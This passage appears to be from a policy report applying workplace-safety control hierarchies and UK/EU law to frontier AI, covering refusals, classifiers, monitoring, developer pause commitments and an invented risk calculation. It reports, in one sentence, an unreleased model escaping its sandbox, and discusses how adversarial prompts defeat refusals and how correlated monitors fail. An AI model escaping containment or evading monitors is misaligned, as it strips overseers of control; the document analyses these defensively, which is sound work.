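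A model's refusal is a fairly weak barrier, because the capability remains in the model and, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, adversarial prompts can get past the refusal. The barrier is also part of the model it guards, so a person who persuades the model to answer has defeated it. If developers respond by making the model more cautious, it starts to refuse ordinary medical questions.

A classifier runs separately from the model, much like the automatic cut-off on a chemical tank. Some classifiers check an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's first classifiers, which withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a general way past them.

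An analyst should check that refusals and classifiers are separate layers of protection. A developer can use another copy of the same model as the classifier, and the two copies may then fail on the same inputs.

#### Identity checks, monitoring and bans

Identity checks range from confirming a payment card to the approved-customer schemes described earlier. Software can do much of the checking, but people usually have to judge whether an applicant's purpose is genuine. A mistaken judgement can also weaken other safeguards. Anthropic lets some security and life-science users apply for adjusted filters, so wrongly approving an attacker could give them a model with less protection than the public version.

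Monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests or accounts, often after the model has answered. Human reviewers are good at ambiguous cases, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow and hard to scale, and that users may not want strangers reading their conversations. Monitoring is an engineering control only when software can act on an alert by itself, for instance by suspending the account.

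Banning an account reliably blocks that account but is much less reliable at stopping the person who used it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model, so a banned user may already have an alternative.

The number of bans is also a poor measure of safety. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the figure for the next six months was 11.4 million. This nearly eightfold rise could reflect better detection, more abuse or more accounts. The totals also include accounts banned for breaking other terms, such as the rules on which countries Anthropic serves.

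#### How the safeguards depend on each other

Each of these safeguards covers a weakness in another. Suppose that a classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests and that each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts has this chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. But a person who can open 20 accounts gets 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63%. The ban is therefore very effective if identity checks keep people to one account each, but does almost nothing otherwise. The distillation campaigns suggest that well-funded groups can get far more than 20 accounts.

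Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that has failed once may fail again in the same way, and one answer provides far less than someone needs to build a weapon. The example still shows why a developer should not present the classifier's success rate as that of the whole system.

### Recent figures on effectiveness

Developers have published some encouraging results on the narrow problem of stopping users from extracting a model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

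These are large improvements, and the attackers were AI models that could adapt during the tests. However, the two models being compared differ in generation as well as in safeguards, so the safeguards may not account for all of the improvement. 日本時事新聞 also notes that OpenAI did not publish how often the new protections block legitimate requests.

In October, Anthropic reported that its new classifiers had cut the amount of reasoning people extracted to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the previous level, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still block nearly 100,000 of them by mistake. Anthropic also acknowledged that some developers had to change their software and that it charges for blocked requests.

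A success rate of 0.2% means that one attempt in 500 gets through, which looks better than the 1 in 100 failure rate of the relief valve in the reactor example. But unlike the pressure in a reactor, people can study a safeguard and change how they attack it. The measured rate covers only the attacks tried so far, so an analyst should ask when the developer measured it and give it less weight as it ages. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

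These figures show that engineering controls around a model can improve quickly when a company puts effort into them, but they don't measure protection against biological weapons. OpenAI changed its rules as well as its software on 20 November, when a revised policy took effect that explicitly forbids extracting protected reasoning. The 0.2% comes from tests of the software, and the policy change presumably had no effect on how well the attacking models did.

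### The counterpart of protective equipment

For frontier AI, the equivalent of respirators and gloves is what people exposed to misuse do to protect themselves, such as repairing software, keeping backups or stocking vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supporting ecosystem" measures that developers can take to help. Developers give governments and other organisations information, tools and early warnings, but people outside the company still have to use them.

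PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, needed this kind of protection in October 2026. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws found by security researchers in audits using OpenAI and Google models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

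By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, which shows that unpatched sites were in real danger. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. However, five days is too short to call the response a success, and nobody knows how much the patches contributed to the lack of reported mass attacks.

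The right level for a patch again depends on the hazard. A patch eliminates a particular flaw in PHP, but if the hazard is a model that can find flaws, a patch is closer to a respirator, because the model is still there and may find another. Each website's owner has to install the patch, just as each worker has to put on a respirator, and those who don't remain exposed. Unlike a respirator, a patch keeps working after the owner has forgotten about it. Limiting access to a site is more like sending everyone out of the printing room until the air clears.

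NIOSH's ranking would put all of this last, but some researchers think it deserves far more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology.

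Their argument is stronger for AI than it would be for solvent. A factory's managers control the only printer in the building, so they can usually do better than handing out masks. But no single developer controls all the models that can find software flaws, and a classifier protects people only from the model it screens. Patching a website protects it against that flaw even if the attacker switches from Claude to a distilled copy of it or a model whose weights anyone can download.

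Developers should not count resilience among their own safeguards, though, unless they have helped to provide it. Otherwise, a company could release a dangerous model and take credit for the work of website administrators who had to respond. That work also falls on people who did not create the risk, and a small charity has fewer engineers to do it than a large organisation such as the BBC.

How much resilience can achieve depends on how quickly people can respond. Programmers can write a software patch in days and distribute it worldwide in minutes. Anthropic plans to recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond early to new biological threats, but a vaccine takes much longer than a patch to develop, test and distribute, and many people would rely on respirators until one was available.

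## Whether elimination has to be considered first

The strength of a control is separate from the order in which people consider it. A developer can agree that forgoing a training run protects people more completely than a classifier does, yet consider forgoing the run only after every classifier has failed. European workplace law sets the order by requiring employers to ask first whether they can avoid a risk.

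### The legal order of prevention

The European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work lists nine general principles of prevention. The first is "avoiding risks" and the second is "evaluating the risks which cannot be avoided". Combating risks at source comes third, replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous comes sixth, and giving workers instructions comes last. Britain copied the list almost word for word into its Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999.

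The nine principles are not a strict ranking of controls. Adapting to technical progress is fifth, ahead of substitution, but is not generally thought to protect people better. The order of the first two matters more, because it puts avoiding a risk before assessing it in detail. A factory that moulds its part numbers into the plastic does not need to study how much solvent vapour its staff would have breathed.

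Under narrower rules, avoidance in practice usually means doing the same job in a safer way. Britain's manual handling regulations of 1992 require employers to avoid, so far as is reasonably practicable, having staff lift or carry loads that could injure them. The 2005 regulations on work at height forbid such work where people could reasonably do the job safely in another way. A window cleaner, for instance, might work from the ground with a long pole.

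### What "reasonably practicable" means

Many British safety duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual authority on this phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after an unsupported section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, an employer must take a safety measure unless it can show that the money, time and trouble involved are in "gross disproportion" to the risk the measure would avert.

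The test is designed to favour safety. Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £20,000. An employer who simply compared costs and benefits would not fit the guard, but £30,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £20,000, so the employer should probably fit it. If the guard cost £2 million, the employer could refuse. The law sets no fixed ratio, although the Health and Safety Executive expects employers to accept a larger disproportion where the risk is higher.

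In a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the employer must also prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The European Commission argued that the British qualification was too lenient to satisfy the 1989 directive, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007.

### Whether the law can require giving up an activity

In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), the House of Lords considered whether a reasonably careful employer would have closed a factory because its floor was slippery. A storm had flooded the factory and left oil on the floor. The managers spread all the sawdust they had, but it did not cover the whole floor, and a worker slipped on an untreated patch. The judges decided that the danger was not serious enough to require closure. They treated closure as a precaution to weigh against the danger, so a more serious danger might have required it.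 The claim was for negligence, where the test is less strict on employers than gross disproportion.

The Health and Safety Executive goes further in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how it makes decisions. It divides risks into three regions:

- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is so small that it usually needs no further action.
- **Tolerable:** people may accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
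- **Unacceptable:** the activity has to stop or change, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

As a guide, the unacceptable region starts at a one in 1,000 chance of death each year for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. For a single major industrial activity, the regulator would regard an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

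If an activity's risk is tolerable, a company can argue that giving up the activity would cost too much. It normally cannot make that argument if the risk is unacceptable. If a developer estimated a one in 1,000 chance each year that its model would kill 50 people, the risk would be five times the industrial limit. That limit was not designed for AI, but no developer could meet such a limit merely by showing that its model was useful.

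Radiation law comes closest to requiring a decision on whether an activity should go ahead at all before work starts. Its first principle, justification, is that a practice must do enough good to outweigh the harm it may cause to health. Under British regulations from 2004, nobody may introduce a new type of practice involving radiation until the government has decided that it is justified. Ministers made that decision for two new reactor designs in 2010. European rules forbid adding radioactive substances to toys, cosmetics and food, because the benefit is too small to justify any extra exposure.

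Regulators can also stop work that is too dangerous. A British inspector can prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, even if it has not started. The EU's Seveso III directive (2012), which covers major industrial accidents, requires governments to forbid the use of a plant whose safety measures are "seriously deficient". Under the principles of prevention, an employer should consider how to avoid risks while planning the work, but a regulator usually closes a plant only after finding that its safeguards are inadequate.

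The Compensation Act 2006 also lets a court in England and Wales consider whether requiring a precaution would "prevent a desirable activity from being undertaken at all". The duty to consider avoidance first therefore applies much more widely than the duty to choose it.

### When developers say they would stop

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

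Under the Seoul commitments, a company assesses the risk, tries to reduce it, and gives up the model if that fails. This is much closer to a regulator's power to close a deficient plant than to an employer's duty to try to avoid a risk first. The companies' own frameworks mostly follow the same order.

#### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not follow the safety procedures for their level of capability. Williams and Freund explain that it allowed itself an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe.

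The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In such cases, Anthropic promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Under that version, if a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would start with temporary measures. If those were inadequate, it would replace a public model with a less capable one, or delete weights it could not secure. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely, so the most complete controls again came last.

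The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the general promise to pause because of the collective action problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes two promises to delay that depend on how Anthropic's competitors are doing, but both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

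A model could therefore help a novice make a biological weapon without triggering either promise, no matter how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was. For such a model, Anthropic instead promises to maintain its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain them.

Anthropic's test for going ahead also gives safety less weight than the gross disproportion test in British law. In its Risk Reports, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally make the final decision, also run the business that profits from those benefits.

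Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in November 2026 it did delay a model. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's announcement. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

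News reports differed about what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The quoted passage is about pretraining. Delaying training is more protective than delaying release, because an untrained model has no weights to steal.

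This delay comes closer to the legal order than any other case here. Anthropic acted before the run started, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, according to Nolan. But it was asking when it could train the model safely, rather than whether it should train it at all. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

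Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, but they might react differently to a cancelled model.

#### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level, it is supposed to "halt further development".

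This rule applies once a model is Critical, so it gives poor guidance to a company that does not yet know whether its model is. OpenAI was in that position in August 2026, when it said that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra and paused some of its work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The partial pause was more cautious than waiting for proof but less cautious than a complete halt.

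Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. The revision may well produce a better rule, but it also shows how much weaker a company's condition for stopping is than a legal one, since OpenAI could rewrite its condition in the same month that a model came close to meeting it.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models whose risks may be too great for the available mitigations. In that case, the company's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The word "may" leaves the decision to managers, who could choose another response without breaking a promise.

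Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, is firmer. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, and mitigations cannot deal with the risk, Meta is to "stop development". A small number of experts may keep access to the model, so Meta need not delete it. Meta promises to protect it from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That wording could let Meta skip a protective measure simply because it was bad for business, whereas a British employer would have to show that the measure's cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

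#### The EU code and the American state laws

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most demanding condition. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The default is therefore to stop, and the developer has to justify continuing. However, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Meta declined to sign.

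The code lists several responses to unacceptable risks, including restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. It controls whether developers may proceed, but does not require them to consider forgoing a model before they consider protecting people from it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively internally. The law has no matching requirement for the decision to train a model.

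The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Even the original ban would have applied only to deployment, so a developer could still have trained and kept such a model.

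Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own condition for stopping, but would find it hard to show that the company had broken a vague one.

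Williams and Freund point out that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. That probably helps explain why the laws, like the frameworks, concentrate on safeguards and deployment.

| Document | What triggers a stop | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Mitigations cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | Not develop or deploy the model |
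| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Safety procedures have fallen behind capability | Pause scaling or delay deployment, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A highly capable model, combined with a clear lead or well-protected competitors | Delay until its safeguards are good enough, or its lead has gone |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Critical capability, with no adequate safeguards specified | Halt further development |
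| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Available mitigations may not be sufficient | Consider a hold on deployment or development |
| Meta (February 2025) | Unique help with a catastrophe that mitigations cannot prevent | Stop development and limit access |
| EU code (2025) | The developer cannot determine that the risks are acceptable | Not proceed until they are |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No general trigger in the law | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

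### Three adaptations of the ranking to AI

Safety researchers have also tried to apply established risk management to AI, and they disagree about where to start. A white paper from York has five levels, with engineered controls at the top. It omits elimination and substitution, which NIOSH ranks above engineering controls, so someone working down the list would never reach the question of whether to build the system. The omission is reasonable for an engineer who has to make a finished model safe and has no power to cancel it, but it is much more serious for the executives who approve training runs.

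Ziosi and colleagues start one step earlier, with the training data, and order their four groups of mitigations from there to the wider ecosystem. Starting with the data allows some elimination through filtering, but measures on the training data apply only if the developer is going to train a model.

The order of Ziosi and colleagues' headings may only reflect how developers build a system. Their paper set out to list unsolved problems, not to recommend solutions, so it would be unfair to read the order as advice to leave elimination until last. They left out insurance and risk acceptance because these do not reduce harm, a reason that does not apply to avoidance.

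In Ziosi and colleagues' version of the risk management process, the question fits naturally into the first stage, planning, when an organisation defines the purpose of the system and decides how much risk is acceptable. Mitigation is the fifth and last stage. They cite guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, which asks organisations to specify why they are developing a system. A developer could also specify whether it needs a new model for that purpose. However, the only decisions they list by name under risk evaluation are about deployment.

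Feakins and colleagues follow the traditional order most closely. They call eliminating hazards the first line of defence and turn to reducing risk only where elimination is impossible. They note that it may not always be possible, particularly because frontier AI development is so complex.

The worked example from Feakins and colleagues shows how quickly a developer can pass over the first step. The hazard is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which comes from information in its training data. They say that developers cannot completely design out this ability, because there is too much data to filter perfectly. They then turn to training the model to refuse, and to further training that makes it reason about safety rules before it answers. They do not discuss forgoing the model, or training a narrower one on a set of documents small enough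 for people to check.

The example is short and illustrative, so its omissions do not show that the method is bad. But an analyst should not accept "we cannot remove this from the model" as proof that "we cannot avoid this risk".

#### Gross disproportion and infinite harm

Feakins and colleagues also note that if a developer treats the end of humanity as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest that the British principle of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable eases this problem, because a developer may go ahead once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

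This does not work if the harm really is infinite. Suppose that forgoing a model would cost $100 billion and would remove a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. A billionth of an infinite harm is still infinite, so $100 billion cannot be disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to forgo the model. The same would be true at one in a trillion. If forgoing the model also slightly raised the chance that a rival would cause the catastrophe, both options would carry an infinite expected harm, and the developer could not use the test to choose between them.

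The developer therefore has to give the harm a finite value, however large, or set a maximum probability of harm that it will not exceed, whatever the benefits. The Health and Safety Executive's unacceptable region sets a maximum of this kind. A maximum probability is easier to explain to the public, but it is only as reliable as the estimate a company compares with it, and nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened.

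### Whether developers have the order wrong

Developers have reasons to leave the decision to stop until last, because a frontier model can help people find new medicines or repair insecure software, and forgoing it gives up those benefits along with the danger. British law takes such losses into account. Large benefits can be a reason to train a model, but they don't justify putting off the question of whether to train it. The designers of a nuclear reactor also expect large benefits, and they still need a justification decision before anyone can operate it.

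The benefits may also go to different people from those who bear the risk. A company's customers choose to use its model, but the victims of an epidemic would not have chosen the risk. The Health and Safety Executive's limit on tolerable risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. A developer that cites benefits to justify a model should therefore say who receives them and whether an existing model could provide most of them.

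Uncertainty is a better defence of the developers' order. An employer usually knows that a solvent is toxic before buying it, whereas a developer has to predict what a new model will be able to do. Suppose each planned model has a 5% chance of being too dangerous for the available safeguards. If a company forgoes all of them, it gives up, on average, 19 acceptable models for every dangerous one. If it instead tests each model during training and stops when it finds a danger, it gives up only the dangerous ones, provided the tests work.

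This argument depends on the developer finding the danger before it causes harm. The developer usually has time to find the potential for public misuse, because it can test the model before releasing it. Theft is harder to prevent this way, since a thief can copy the weights while the tests are still running. When a model acts harmfully during training, the first clear evidence of the danger may be the accident itself. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

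A condition that takes effect only after a bad test result is therefore a reasonable main control for public misuse, but a poor one for the other two hazards. For those, the developer needs to have security and isolation in place before the training run starts, and to delay the run if they are not ready. Anthropic did this in November.

Competition gives developers another reason not to stop alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one developer would mostly hand the lead to others. Workplace law has no real equivalent of this defence, so an employer cannot excuse an unguarded machine by arguing that its staff would otherwise have been injured at a rival's factory.

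The comparison is imperfect, because a rival's model may endanger everyone, while a rival's factory does not endanger the first company's neighbours. Displacement can therefore be a sound reason to reject avoidance in a particular case, but it does not explain why avoidance should be considered last. To share a pause, companies must agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would supervise it. They are more likely to agree before any of them has a finished model to protect.

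Developers are right that they will often have to train a model before they can judge it, but wrong to treat forgoing the run as an emergency measure. The legal order of controls requires them to consider cancelling a risky project before training, when cancelling still costs little and leaves no model to safeguard, but it does not require them to cancel every such project.

In practice, this means the developer writes down its decision before committing the computing power. It should explain why an existing or narrower model would not be enough, what people would lose if nobody trained the new one, and what level of risk it would refuse to accept whatever the benefits. It should also name the person who made the decision, as the US military standard requires when a programme accepts a risk.

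Current safety documentation mostly comes too late to inform the decision whether to train a model. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models already in use at the company or by the public. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, but pretraining has already produced a capable set of weights by then. Either company could do the same analysis before deciding whether to train. The analysis would then be a forecast, which is less certain than a test of the finished model, so the company would have to update it as results came in.

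## A worked ranking and the checks to make on it

A developer that records its decision before training has to show how it compared the options in enough detail for someone else to check the comparison. The case below is invented, and all its numbers are illustrative.

### Three options for one model

A developer is planning a model that would be very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It writes this hazard statement:

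> Our planned model could break into hospital software. A customer, a thief with a copy of the weights or one of our staff could use it to shut down a hospital's systems, which would harm patients. This analysis covers every copy we control, and any use that would move to other developers if we held back.

The developer could forgo the training run, train the model but use it only internally, or release it to the public with safeguards. The hierarchy of controls ranks forgoing the run first. It does not clearly rank the other two, because both combine engineering and administrative controls, so the developer needs figures to compare them.

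#### Releasing the model

The developer expects 10 serious attempts a year to use the public model against a hospital. Layer-of-protection analysis, a method from process safety, gives the number that succeed by multiplying the frequency of attempts by the failure rate of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Share of attempts it fails to stop | Attempts still going, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 10 |
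| Identity checks | 0.3 | 3 |
| Classifier | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Monitoring | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Usage policy | No credit | 0.045 |

Public use therefore causes 0.045 harmful events a year, or one every 22 years on average. The calculation includes no separate reduction for the usage policy because its text does not stop deliberate misuse, and the failure rate for monitoring already accounts for the bans that enforce it.

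The developer also expects 0.010 events a year from theft of the weights and 0.005 from misuse by its own staff. These bring the total for release to 0.060 events a year, or about one every 17 years.

#### Holding back

Suppose that 40% of the public use moves to equally risky rival models if the developer holds back. That use would cause 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 events a year. Forgoing training leaves only this displaced harm, while withholding release also leaves the harm from theft and internal misuse, for a total of 0.033 events a year.

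If rivals are equally safe, the figures match the hierarchy, and each step towards caution reduces the harm. The order changes if rivals are riskier.

| Rivals' risk per use, compared with the developer's | Release | Withhold release | Forgo training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| 2.5 times | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 3 times | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| 3.33 times | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
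| 5 times | 0.060 | 0.105 | 0.090 |

The two break-even ratios come from the displacement formula. If rivals are k times as risky, the displaced use causes 0.018k events a year. Withholding release does as much harm as releasing when

0.015 + 0.018k = 0.060, so k = 0.045 ÷ 0.018 = 2.5

Forgoing training also removes the 0.015 from theft and internal misuse, so it breaks even later:

0.018k = 0.060, so k = 0.060 ÷ 0.018 = 3.33

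When rivals are three times as risky, withholding the model is the worst of the three options and forgoing training is still the best. A developer can therefore fairly argue against withholding a finished model, but it cannot use the same argument to justify training one.

In every row, forgoing training leads to 0.015 fewer events a year than withholding release. That advantage disappears if forgoing training prevents safety research that would have avoided more than 0.015 events a year.

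The figures also treat every event as equally bad, which is doubtful for theft, since a thief keeps the weights and can use them again. If one theft does as much harm as ten ordinary events, theft counts for 0.100 instead of 0.010. The total for release then rises to 0.150, and forgoing training would do more harm than good only if rivals were more than eight times as risky.

### When safeguards fail together

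The calculation for release assumes that monitoring catches 70% of the attempts that get past the classifier. Suppose instead that the developer built both safeguards from the same model, so a request disguised well enough to fool the classifier always fools the monitoring too. Public use then causes

10 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.15 events a year

and the total under release rises from 0.060 to 0.165, or one event every six years.

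The developer could miss this error even after careful testing. Monitoring may still catch 70% of all attempts, as the developer measured, but the classifier would have blocked those attempts anyway. The developer needs to know how often monitoring catches attempts that the classifier misses.

Correcting the error can also change the ranking. In the case where rivals were assumed to be three times as risky, if their models do not have the same flaw, forgoing training still leaves 0.054 events a year and withholding release 0.069, but releasing the model now leaves 0.165 and drops from second place to third. The rivals' risk is actually about 0.9 times the developer's true risk. The developer had thought it was safer than its competitors because it had missed a fault in its own safeguards.

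If the rivals' safeguards do share the flaw, and their models really are three times as risky, release instead does the least harm, with forgoing training leaving 0.180 and withholding release 0.195. An analyst who corrects the developer's figures should check whether the same correction applies to its rivals.

Even partial dependence can change the ranking. With the unflawed rivals, withholding the model becomes better than releasing it once monitoring misses more than 36% of what gets past the classifier. The developer had assumed 30%, and few developers could measure a failure rate accurately enough to distinguish the two.

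The failure rate assumed for identity checks is also open to doubt. If every serious attacker can get an account, the rate is 1 instead of 0.3, and the total again comes to 0.165. The distillation campaigns suggest that this is realistic for well-funded groups.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer could be a board member, an outside auditor or a colleague from another team. Most of the errors worth looking for make the developer's preferred option seem safer than it is. A reviewer can find them without knowing how to build a model.

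#### A hazard redefined to suit the control

Suppose the developer in the example wants to keep its model in-house and redefines the hazard as "public access to the model". Withholding release then seems to eliminate the hazard and reduce the remaining risk to zero, but the remaining risk is 0.033 under the original definition.

The reviewer should check that every option is measured against the same hazard statement, and that the developer wrote the statement before choosing an option. If the statement changed later, the developer should explain why.

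#### A usage policy counted as a protection layer

If the developer assumed that its usage policy fails 1 time in 10, the rate credited to a trained operator who responds to an alarm, the calculated harm from public use would fall from 0.045 to 0.0045. The total calculated risk would fall by about two-thirds, to 0.0195, although nothing about the model or its users had changed.

A reviewer can ask the developer to describe an attack that the policy's text alone would stop. If the answer involves closing an account or blocking a request, the developer has counted that safeguard twice.

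#### Safeguards treated as independent

The reviewer should ask what each pair of safeguards has in common. Both may rely on the same underlying model, the same examples of bad requests, the same servers or the same small team. At Bhopal, all four safeguards depended on the same management, which let them fall into disrepair.

The developer can get better evidence than a description by collecting attacks that have already got past the classifier and running them against the monitoring. If monitoring misses 60 out of 100, its failure rate in the calculation should be 0.6, which brings the total under release to 0.105. If nobody has done such a test, the cautious choice is to assume that monitoring stops none of the attacks that get past the classifier.

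#### Displacement asserted without an estimate

A developer that argues "someone else will build it anyway" should estimate what share of the dangerous use would move to rivals' models and how risky those models are, and state what period the figures cover. If it will not, the reviewer can work out what figures it would have to believe for the argument to hold. The table uses the original figures for theft, internal misuse and public use.

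| Share of use that moves to rivals | Withholding release increases harm if rivals are more than | Forgoing training increases harm if rivals are more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times as risky | 6.67 times as risky |
| 40% | 2.5 times as risky | 3.33 times as risky |
| 80% | 1.25 times as risky | 1.67 times as risky |
| 100% | Equally risky | 1.33 times as risky |

Even if every dangerous user moved to a rival, forgoing the training run would increase harm only if the rivals were at least a third riskier. A developer may have good reasons to believe they are, but it should have to present those reasons.

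The check also applies to developers that hold back. A company that withholds its model and ignores displacement would report a remaining risk of 0.015, less than half of the 0.033 in the full calculation.

#### Elimination dismissed without reasons

A safety document may dismiss forgoing the training run as unrealistic in one sentence, then devote 80 pages to classifiers. The reviewer should look for the same information about forgoing the run as about any other option, including an estimate of the remaining harm and an account of the benefits lost. The reviewer should also check when the developer wrote its reasons, because those written after it had paid for the computing power are more likely to be excuses.

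### The EPA's rule on safer alternatives

US chemical regulation has a detailed model for recording why a company rejected a safer option. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances. In 2024 the EPA required refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in the programme's strictest tier to carry out a "safer technologies and alternatives analysis".

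According to the EPA, such an analysis covers all four tiers of process safety, from inherently safer design to procedures. Some sites have to do more, including refineries that use hydrofluoric acid for alkylation, sites within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant that the programme covers, and sites that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.

These sites must also assess whether the inherently safer options are practicable. The rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, requires the owner to document its conclusion and any methods used to reach it. The sites must then adopt at least one passive measure, an inherently safer measure, or a combination of other measures that protects people equally well.

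The use of hydrofluoric acid in refineries shows what such a record would contain. The acid is lethal at 30 parts per million, and some refineries have successfully used alternatives such as sulphuric acid. The EPA found estimates from $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a hydrofluoric acid unit. A refinery could conclude that the change was impracticable, but it would have to write down that conclusion and its reasons.

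Under a separate part of the 2024 rule, a company that declines a hazard review's recommendation to protect against floods or power cuts, for example, must give its reasons in the risk management plan it submits to the EPA.

#### Where the rule stood in late 2026

The EPA introduced a version of this requirement in 2017, removed it in 2019 and brought back a stronger one in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and on 24 February 2026 it proposed to drop the analysis for existing processes and keep it only for new ones. The proposal would also end the duty to report reasons for declining recommendations.

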